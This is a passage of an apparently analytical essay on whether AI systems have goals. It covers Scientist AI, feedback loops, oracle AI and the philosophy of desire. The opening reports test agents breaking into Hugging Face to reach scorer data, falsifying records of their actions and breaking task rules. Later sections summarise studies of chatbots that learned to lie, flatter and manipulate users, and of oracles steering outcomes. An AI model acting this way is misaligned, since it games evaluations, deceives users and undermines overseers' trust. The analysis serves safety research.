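The investigation only partly supports Levine's claim that the aim of breaking into Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents took up, came from another AI agent and not a person. The idea spread between agents. One asked on the board for a way into restricted data on Hugging Face, another took up the search, and hundreds joined after early successes. But the agents' original tasks came from the test's instructions, and for most of them the attack was a new way to get a passing score. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions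 or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

Better evidence that agents took up one another's goals comes from experiments in which they risked their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. It had some agents recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets to try things that would probably make the recruits' own tasks fail but might help the other agents. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it reasoned "We should obey collective" and appears to have gone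 ahead.

Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little left to sacrifice. Not every agent went along. The agent that had proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt because of the risk to its task, and another called the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, and a researcher said that their training had sometimes included working with other agents.

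The agents' behaviour also changed with what they expected it to achieve, as the greenhouse test requires. The coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test the agents were taking, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it sent to check found no connection. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. This is strong evidence that the agents had goals, if "agent" means a network together with its log and tools.

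It is harder to say how much of this came from the network. Shkolnikov cites the incident as a confounded case, because the prompt supplied the objective while the software kept the agents' state and repeatedly called the model. On this reading, the incident is strong evidence of what such systems can do and how hard they are to control, but not of malicious agency in the models. But the prompt told the agents to use only one method and said that other approaches would fail. Many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds, and continued. The prompt doesn't explain why they valued a passing score above its rules, or why some gave up their own chance of passing to help others.

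Training may explain both. Shkolnikov counts an objective from training as supplied from outside, like one from a prompt, but by that standard hardly any model could have a goal of its own. The source also matters in practice, because a developer who uses the weights in another product carries over any preference in them but not an objective in the scaffold.

Agents that volunteered to end their own runs show little sign of an animal's drive to survive, which fits Drexler's account fairly well. But they were hardly just responding to the task they had been given.

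A variation on the greenhouse test could help separate these explanations. OpenAI could rerun the same weights in a sealed copy of the test and tell some agents that they would pass by honestly reporting that their task was impossible. If those agents left the board alone, they had probably been after a passing score. If they still risked their runs for the others, helping the group had become a goal in its own right. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

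## When users and retraining are counted as part of the system

The widest definition of an AI system includes the people who ask it questions and the people who act on its answers. It also includes the developers, who may use everyone's reactions to train the next version of the network. In each case, an AI without goals can be part of a larger system that has them, but the source of the goals differs.

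### Asking, acting and reacting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could build "tool AI" instead of agents, and gave Google Maps as an example. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action scores best on some measure, such as arrival time. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the result to a person, who can ignore it. A map program may plan routes better than any driver, but the user chooses the destination, and the program plans a route there whatever the user's purpose.

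Besides choosing the destination, the driver steers the car. Suppose someone had built the program to send cars past a certain chain of petrol stations whenever it could. A driver who followed every instruction would serve as the program's actuator, the part of a system that acts directly on the world, even though the program has no control over the car.

People could find the source of both outcomes. Cars reach the patient's house because a nurse wants to go there, and they pass the petrol stations because the program contains a preference for that route.

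Retraining can produce an outcome that no user, engineer or single version of the program aimed for. Suppose the map company trains several versions of its program every month and keeps the one that gets the most five-star ratings. The versions differ slightly by chance, and one overestimates driving times by a few per cent. Drivers like to arrive earlier than expected, so they rate that version highest, and the company uses it as the starting point for the next month's versions. After a year of this, the predicted times are far too long.

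### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People's reactions to a forecast can matter even to a developer who cares only about accuracy, because publishing the forecast can change the event it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month, and the bank's customers read it. If the forecast is 50% or higher, enough of them withdraw their money to make a run 95% likely. If it is lower, they stay calm and a run is 5% likely. A forecast of 70% is wrong because publishing it raises the chance to 95%. Only forecasts of 5% and 95% are still right after the customers read them.

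Accuracy can't decide between these two. A common way to score a forecast is by the squared gap between the number and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected penalties are

for 0.95: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

for 0.05: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

Scoring by log likelihood also gives a tie, so something other than accuracy has to determine whether the bank probably survives. In an ordinary network, that could be an accident of training or a hidden preference, and its predictions would score equally well either way.

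With a small change to the example, the forecast that causes a bank run gets the better score. Suppose the customers are nervous, so that a low forecast still leaves a 20% chance of a run. There are now two accurate forecasts: 0.2, with an expected penalty of 0.16, and 0.95, with an expected penalty of 0.0475, as before. A developer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best record will tend to keep one that causes bank runs, because an outcome that is 95% likely is easier to predict than one that is 80% likely.

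In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor doesn't make this choice. Bengio and colleagues have it answer a separate question for each number that the system might publish: how likely is a run if the system publishes 0.05, and how likely if it publishes 0.95? Each question has a single right answer, whatever the system goes on to publish. The scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | context, do(publish q)).

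The "do" marks the publication as an outside intervention. Normally, a careful forecaster's publishing 0.95 is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. With the "do", the Predictor's estimate accounts for what the publication causes but excludes that evidence.

Both 0.05 and 0.95 satisfy the equation, and a scaffold that selects the less harmful forecast will publish 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the least committal forecast, but that would not help here because the two are equally far from 0.5.

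Sometimes no number satisfies the equation. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more would prompt the government to guarantee all deposits, cutting the risk to 5%, while a lower forecast would leave the risk at 95%. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the forecast closest to the risk that results from it. Here that is about 50%, which is off by 45 percentage points, so releasing nothing seems better.

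All of this requires the Predictor to correctly predict the effects of forecasts that the system never publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest, among other things, setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect results and adding the outcomes to the training data.

### Cutting the loop

The map company and the bank forecaster have the same feedback loop. The weights determine the answers, the answers affect people, the developer records what happened, and the record influences the next set of weights. Consequence-invariant training removes the last link. Under Bengio and colleagues' requirement, nothing in the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the rule for choosing among versions may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. Choosing a bank forecaster by its record after deployment would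 violate the requirement, even though the record measures only accuracy.

The Predictor still learns about consequences. Training penalises it for misjudging how likely a run is after a given announcement, but not for causing a run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. Take two futures that were equally likely under the starting assumptions and swap them, leaving the past alone. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap makes a difference to it. For the training loss J, this means

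J(Q) = J(σQ),

where σ is the swap and σQ is the Predictor after the same swap in its questions. A loss that rewarded a Predictor for making a coin land heads would fail, because swapping heads and tails would change the loss.

One of their examples shows how far such a symmetry can restrict steering. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system announces the probability that the marker will move right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one. A Predictor could therefore bring the marker to +5 while making only accurate forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below +5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

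A Predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right can't do this. If it announces 3/4 at +2, it has to announce 1/4 at −2, which pushes the marker away from +5. It could still hold the marker near 0, because the rule "push right when left of zero, and left when right of zero" stays the same when left and right are swapped. The symmetry rules out only targets that some swap would move. Bengio and colleagues also concede that checking from the outside whether training has this property is hard, and they rely on a separate bound for the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

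Older experiments show why the requirement has to cover the choice among versions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a learner that repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to guess. Guessing above 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next round.

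An ordinary learner, which adjusts its guesses using only the current error, passed this test by keeping its guesses near zero. The researchers then used population-based training, running many learners side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up guessing above 0.5. Each still adjusted its guesses using only the current error, but those that happened to have made their later guesses easier scored better and were copied.

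Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news service. Readers became more interested in the topic the recommender put at the top, and they used the service more if they liked the article there. An outer loop that chose among 20 recommenders by accuracy made them improve faster, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop also caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. One type of reader typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift even without the outer loop, so the evidence concerns only the extra drift.

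The researchers also tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

A further test offered a choice between cooperating and a selfish move that earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that counts only the current reward should always be selfish. Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any outer loop. It seldom changed its choice, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and it credited the resulting reward to the current move. Leaving the future out of the objective is therefore not enough if a learner trains on data its own behaviour has shaped. LawZero uses a fixed dataset,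 which prevents this within a single training run.

### What the cut leaves open

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of deployment, as ordinary observations, to a larger dataset for a later training run. These observations can change what the next Predictor treats as true without rewarding it for anything. One Predictor can still influence the next through them.

Some loops of this kind correct themselves. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors responded by treating these patients less, more of them would become seriously ill, and the next dataset would show it.

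Other loops confirm their own forecasts. If the dataset recorded a bank run but not the forecast that set it off, the next Predictor would learn that banks like this one fail, and it would forecast 0.95 for them again. This loop keeps producing bank runs but has no goal of producing them, because if customers stopped reading the forecasts, the runs would stop and nothing in the loop would adjust to bring them back. Recording each published forecast along with its effects would help the next Predictor distinguish weak banks from banks whose customers were frightened by a forecast.

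A developer could also introduce a preference through the choice of data, for instance by adding only the cases that ended as the company hoped. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody selects data to produce a particular effect, and they do not analyze attacks of this kind.

The requirement also can't control which predictors buyers keep. Suppose two companies each train a medical predictor without using any feedback from hospitals, and by chance one predictor's errors are slightly more reassuring than the other's. Both start with the same number of hospitals. Each year, 90% of the hospitals with the more reassuring predictor renew their contracts, compared with 80% of the others, and neither company finds new customers. After ten years, the more reassuring predictor has (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, times as many hospitals as the other, which is about three quarters of the remaining market.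 Both training runs were consequence-invariant, but the market still selected for an effect on people.

Accuracy limits how much buyers' choices can shape a predictor, because two predictors that both come close to the right probabilities can't differ much in their predictions. Buyers have more to choose between in the scaffold, the explanations and the rules for withholding an answer, all of which a company may redesign to please its customers.

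A feedback loop can form even without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. It can read its earlier tweets and write more controversial versions, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The network's weights stay the same, and the feedback reaches it as text. Consequence-invariant training does not limit this kind of loop, so a pipeline built around Scientist AI would need a separate rule about which results its scaffold may feed back to the network.

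### Training on users' reactions

Chatbot developers often create a feedback loop on purpose by training models on what users like. By 2024, experiments had provided evidence that this could go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who were themselves language models. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and covered four areas: therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics.

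In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, and within a few rounds of training it was lying that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

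Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

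After this training, the chatbot treated people differently depending on how they were likely to rate it, even while its weights were fixed. A preference that began in the loop between users and training had moved into the network, much as a chess network that developers retrain on its own wins keeps favouring wins afterwards. The main weakness of the evidence is that the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful advice.

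Meta has since run a similar loop with real people. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained chatbots on a mixture of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

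| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot on hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using it. But the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still typing. This happened because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have one.

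The predicted number of hearts also had a correlation of 0.95 with real changes across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues therefore propose using this prediction, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release. Users' reactions would then shape the chatbot even if the company stopped training on them.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows how this can happen. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, among other changes, and thinks this probably contributed. People also had a chance to stop the release, because some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it,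 and OpenAI went with the users. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company plans to change how it uses feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. However, users' reactions would still feed into training, and the chatbot would be rewarded for its effects over a longer period, during which it has more opportunity to change what users want. OpenAI's other measures, such as tests for flattery that can block a release, check this feedback loop from outside.

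The pressure towards flattery doesn't require anyone to want it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced it to a covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Here the two things are whether an answer endorses the user's belief and how much reward the answer gets. For light training,

change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward),

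where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistaken beliefs in 40% of its answers, and the average reward is 0.6 for those answers and 0.5 for the others. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, so training with a strength of 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to about 42.4%. The people who supplied the ratings may all prefer the truth on most questions, and a slight average leaning is enough. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop the rise. In this example it would be 0.1.

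Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers retrained each model on the winners. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour, such as false claims about a product, and found increases in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

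The increases are less dramatic than the headline figures. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was from 1.66% of Qwen's posts to 4.79%, and Llama's rate fell. It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. In one version of the sales task, the share of Qwen's pitches with false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate hardly changed. Some of the deception may be a by-product of writing more vividly. Real people did prefer the retrained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

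### Whose goal is it?

Meta's loop of chatbot, users and retraining passes a basic test for having a goal, because the chatbot's replies would change if they led to different reactions. If users started giving hearts to curt replies, for example, the model that predicts hearts would learn this and the next chatbot would be curt. The loop also counts as an agent under the causal definition by Kenton and colleagues, once the boundary includes training. It adjusts slowly, though, because the chatbot in use keeps its weights until Meta trains a new one.

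Some philosophers ask for more than this. Two well-known accounts deal with minds and agents that extend beyond a single person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking.

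A doctor who consults Scientist AI about every patient and accepts every estimate might meet these conditions. The estimates would then be part of what the doctor believes, and if the network were biased, the doctor would be biased too. A doctor who checks each estimate against other evidence treats the AI as a separate adviser, like a colleague. The argument doesn't create a new goal in either case. Otto's notebook helps him reach the museum, but the wish to go there is his. The extended mind argument therefore fits people who use an AI for their own ends, like Karnofsky's driver with a map. It is of little use for describing Meta's loop, because there is no single person at its centre whose mind the chatbot could extend.

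Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is more relevant, because it is about agents that consist of many people. List and Pettit count something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has some motivation about how they should be, and can act on both. This includes even a small robot that finds fallen cylinders and stands them up.

List and Pettit also explain how a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose a company releases a model only if users like it and it is safe, and three managers vote. Ann believes both. Bo thinks users like it but doubts it is safe, and Cy thinks it is safe but that users dislike it. If they vote on each question separately, each wins a majority and the company releases the model, although only Ann would have done so. List and Pettit argue that a group that wants consistent views can't always follow the majority on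 every question, so its attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes.

A company like OpenAI is a good candidate for a group agent. It launched a model, decided the launch was a mistake and reversed it. Meta's loop meets the three conditions in a weaker sense. The model that predicts hearts represents how users react, the training objective serves as a motivation, and the chatbot's replies are the actions. The loop is at least as good a candidate as the robot with the cylinders, but only the people who run it can reconsider whether hearts are worth having.

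*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* offers a way to describe this difference. It defines "functional agency" by three abilities: producing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. A system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its parts do not, because interaction between the parts can supply what each lacks. The paper argues this mostly by analogy with psychology and biology, but Meta's loop is a fairly clear example. The chatbot in use doesn't adapt to changes in what earns a heart, and the model that predicts hearts doesn't talk to anyone, but together with retraining they do both.

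Functional agency is autonomy in choosing the means to a goal, which is weaker than autonomy in choosing the goal itself. Most of the experiments with user feedback fit this description. Engineers gave the loop its goal by choosing hearts, thumbs-up ratings or sales as the target, but nobody chose the surprising methods the system used to get them: repeated goodbyes, lies about bookings and false product claims.

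A market that rewards reassuring medical forecasts is different because nobody sets its target. Each hospital only renews the contract it is happiest with. The market as a whole has no representation of how forecasts affect hospitals, so it falls short of functional agency and of List and Pettit's conditions. It is more like natural selection, which favours some traits over others without any model of what they do. This makes it a weaker candidate for having a goal. It is also harder to correct, because Meta's engineers could avoid the repeated goodbyes by lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, but nobody has a setting like that for a market.

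## Why a system that cannot act may still have goals

Although adding users, retraining and competition to an AI can produce goals that the AI itself lacks, taking away its ability to act on the world may not remove any goals it has.

LawZero's account of agency gives a reason to think that a system that cannot act may still have goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* builds on frameworks by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark and divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence (learning, memory and reasoning), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness.

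A system's ability to act and its goal-directedness can vary independently. A welding robot that follows a fixed script has a powerful arm but no preference about the result. If a car door arrives ten centimetres out of place, the robot makes the same movements and misses it, because nothing in the script depends on whether the weld succeeds. A chess program that shows its moves on a screen cannot move the pieces, but it prefers winning to losing and would choose the same moves if it had an arm.

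Fornasiere and colleagues write that a highly intelligent and goal-directed system with no affordances "cannot affect the world", but they don't say that it has no goals. Removing a system's actuators can make it non-agentic in LawZero's sense without changing its goals.

To get from "it has no actuators" to "it has no goals", an argument needs some further premises:

1. The AI has no actuators.
2. A system without actuators cannot influence what happens in the world.
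3. A system that cannot influence what happens is not disposed to bring anything about.
4. To have a goal is to be disposed to bring something about.
5. Therefore, the AI has no goals.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Philosophers have argued most about whether wanting something requires a disposition to act.

### Wanting without acting

In his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures who are rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have beliefs, emotions and desires, such as a hope for sun, but they are incapable of any behaviour and "are not even disposed to behave in any way". *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a philosophy blog post, quotes the passage.

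If the story of the Weather Watchers makes sense, desire doesn't require a disposition to act. Strawson thought desire is essentially linked to pleasure instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a simple theory of this kind holds that to want sun is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems sunny and displeasure when it doesn't. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers show that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but questions the claim about pleasure.

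The Weather Watcher story is less convincing for AI. It is easy to believe that a Weather Watcher wants sun when we picture its disappointment at the rain, but nobody knows whether any AI has feelings. A Weather Watcher without feelings would only observe the weather and form beliefs about it, and it's much less clear that it would want anything.

Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, used a similar story about pain to attack logical behaviourism, the view that the meaning of words like "pain" ties them to behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. Their descendants, the "X-worlders", won't even admit that they know what pain is. Putnam argued that they are still in pain, because pain is a cause of behaviour and a cause can be present without its usual effects. Similarly, doctors identify polio by the virus,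 which a patient can have without the textbook symptoms.

Putnam also explained how an outsider could find out whether the X-worlders feel pain. Scientists might discover waves coming from human brains and learn to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same decoding turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent English complaints about pain, that would be good evidence that they were suffering. Researchers who probe a neural network's activations are attempting something similar. As Putnam noted, a decoding that works on one kind of mind may mislead on another, and these researchers face the same difficulty.

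The point about causes applies to desire as well as pain. A desire produces behaviour only in combination with beliefs and other desires, so a person can want a drink for years and never take one. Similarly, Putnam says in a note that we can't predict how a creature will behave from its preference for A over B unless we also know its other preferences and its beliefs.

However, the X-worlders hide their pain because they want to avoid disgrace, and that desire constantly shapes their behaviour. The story therefore shows that a particular desire could never show in behaviour, but not that a creature could have desires if none of them ever affected what it did. A behaviourist could also reply that the X-worlders are disposed to scream but that a stronger disposition holds them back.

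People with locked-in syndrome want things but can do almost nothing about them. The usual cause is a stroke in the pons, a part of the brainstem that carries the brain's commands to the muscles. Patients are awake and can think, but they cannot speak or move their limbs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a person with the syndrome has "zero affordances", but this is true only of the most severe form, because most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye while an assistant recited the alphabet.

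Bauby still had desires after his stroke, even before somebody worked out the blinking code. His case refutes the inference that a system that loses its actuators also loses its goals. But it doesn't help Strawson, because paralysis doesn't turn a person into a Weather Watcher. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysed people are frustrated partly because they still have dispositions to act, which no longer lead to actions.

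### If wanting is being disposed to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that desires are dispositions to act. In a common version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend a theory of this type. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* reports their answer to Strawson, which is that the Weather Watchers don't have desires. They hold that if a being could do nothing to promote an outcome, it may have some other attitude to that outcome, but it doesn't desire it.

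There are good reasons to accept this view. We attribute desires mainly to explain and predict what people do, and a Weather Watcher's supposed desire for sun explains nothing it does. An engineer has a similar reason to agree, since a preference that could never affect an AI's outputs would do no harm. If a goal is a preference that shapes a system's outputs, Döring and Eker are right about the Weather Watchers, which have no outputs.

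Some theories allow desires in a being that can never act. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanisms behind reward-based learning, which a creature could have even if it could neither move nor feel. On this theory, a neural network might have desires while it learned from rewards and lose them when its developers stopped updating its weights, which seems an odd way for a desire to end. Owens (2014) defends a broader view, on which desires are dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. On this view, a Weather Watcher whose thoughts kept returning to the sun could want it to shine.

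Even on the strictest of these theories, an AI without actuators need not be like a Weather Watcher. A disposition is conditional, so a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A glass wrapped in thick foam won't break when dropped, but it's still fragile, because the foam hasn't changed the glass itself. Philosophers call a disposition masked when an object still has it but something else stops it from showing.

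Paralysis masks a person's dispositions in much this way, without removing them, and isolating a computer can do the same to an AI's. The chess program is still disposed to play winning moves even if it has no arm to move the pieces. The faulty premise is therefore that a system unable to influence anything has no disposition to bring anything about. People can reject that premise without believing in Weather Watchers.

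Döring and Eker, as quoted in the blog post, say that someone who desires an outcome must have at least one type of action that they don't consider useless for promoting it. This condition is about what a being thinks rather than what it can do, so an AI on an isolated computer would meet it if it expected its operators to act on its answers, even if they never did.

### What would it do if someone connected it?

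If a system's goals can be masked dispositions, one way to look for them is to ask what the system would do if it were connected to actuators. The chess program would play to win, while the scripted welder would still weld the same spot even if it had wheels and a second arm.

A medical case from 2022 comes close to this test in a person. A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, had lost even the ability to communicate with his eyes. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, and over several months he learned to select letters by changing the activity of his neurons to raise and lower the pitch of a tone. He asked for particular foods and invited his young son to watch a film with him. His wish to spend time with his son did not come from the electrodes, which only gave him a way to express it.

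The same test can give the wrong answer if the connection supplies the goal. The accurate network in the greenhouse example only estimates the chance of overheating. Connecting it to a vent requires a rule for choosing an action, and that rule contains the preference for a cool greenhouse. A chess program that already selects a move needs only an arm to carry it out. The test is fair only when the connection carries out a choice the system has already made.

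Strawson made a similar distinction for dispositions in general. He argued that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates this with a pile of the chemicals that make up a human body. The pile is not disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, even though an opera lover assembled from it would.

Milligan adds that the conditions cannot include a change in what someone considers desirable. Otherwise Gandhi would count as disposed to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to think it good. People who connect AI systems to tools routinely make this kind of change. If a developer gives a language model a web browser and also instructs it to sell as many holidays as possible, the model's sales efforts are little evidence of what it preferred before.

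Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which actions would work, but the test for AI should probably be more lenient. In his view, someone who would act only after learning that an action was effective doesn't yet have a disposition to act, only a disposition to form one. Milligan notes that Michael Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, considered this distinction a quibble, but replies that it matters for judging character because it separates people who are already corrupt from people who are merely weak. But a tester who connects a system to a vent has to tell it which switch opens the vent, just as the man with the electrodes had to learn how to control the tone. If the system then works steadily to keep the greenhouse cool, the information about the switch doesn't explain why it favours cool over warm.

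The connection might also change the system's preferences during the test. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the conditions that should trigger it also remove it. The term comes from C. B. Martin, whose example was an electrical device that could make a wire live or dead at the moment something touched it. An AI developer could create a similar problem by accident. If a company gives an AI tools and keeps training it on the results it achieves with them, the AI may acquire a preference it didn't have when the company connected it. If the company's software switches to a more cautious model whenever someone turns the tools on, the test will miss a preference the original model had. A fair test keeps the same weights, stops further training and adds no instructions about what to aim for.

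Even then, one connection may not be enough, since a predictor that lies to steer a loop can answer accurately whenever the loop already produces the outcome the predictor favours. The tester needs to connect it in several ways and compare the results. Using real actuators with a very capable system would also be reckless, so the tester would have to simulate them and hope that the system couldn't tell.

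### An answer is already an affordance

The AI discussed so far cannot influence anything, but hardly any useful system is like that. If a doctor prescribes a drug because of a probability the AI displayed, the AI has affected a patient without having an actuator. People act on an AI's advice, so any answer that someone reads is an affordance.

Researchers have studied this problem under the name oracle AI, meaning an AI that only answers questions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how people might control a superintelligent oracle. It considers physical isolation, the possibility that the oracle would manipulate the people who talk to it, and which questions would be safe to ask. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains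 potentially dangerous".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies the same reasoning to an AI confined to an isolated computer, which has some affordances because it can interact with its operators. Limiting an AI to the internet does not restrict it much either. The paper points out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

It also warns that an oracle with the seemingly harmless goal of long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Such an oracle would have a reason to influence people and could do so through its answers.

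Suppose a city asks an oracle how many people will catch flu next month. If nobody hears the forecast, 10,000 people will. If the city publishes a forecast of 10,000, many residents get vaccinated and only 4,000 fall ill. If it publishes 7,000, fewer do and 7,000 fall ill. An oracle that is rewarded when its published forecast comes true will answer 7,000, and 3,000 more people will get flu than if it had answered 10,000. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a way to separate predicting an outcome from influencing it.

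Armstrong and O'Rorke's "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from people, waits to see what happens and scores the forecast automatically. The reward is

R′ = I × R,

where R is the score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it. With a suitable scoring rule, the oracle does best by forecasting the average result when nobody reads the forecast, which in this example is 10,000. In most months the city does read it, people get vaccinated and the forecast turns out to be wrong. That is what the city wants from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risks in general, and proposes a version that hides the answer only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

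*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why the original counterfactual oracle design works. An ordinary question-answering system has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. The counterfactual oracle has the incentive only when nobody reads its answer, and then it lacks the ability. The oracle still has the goal of getting a high score, but the design removes its ability to influence the world in exactly the cases where doing so would raise that score.

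This works only if the oracle's sole goal is a high score. Suppose training had also left it with a preference for keeping people unvaccinated, and the system had a 1% chance of hiding its answer. The oracle could forecast 7,000 and accept a slightly lower average reward, because in the other 99% of cases the low forecast would keep vaccination down. Changing when answers count towards the reward wouldn't remove this preference, because it doesn't depend on the reward.

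### Why LawZero restricts both

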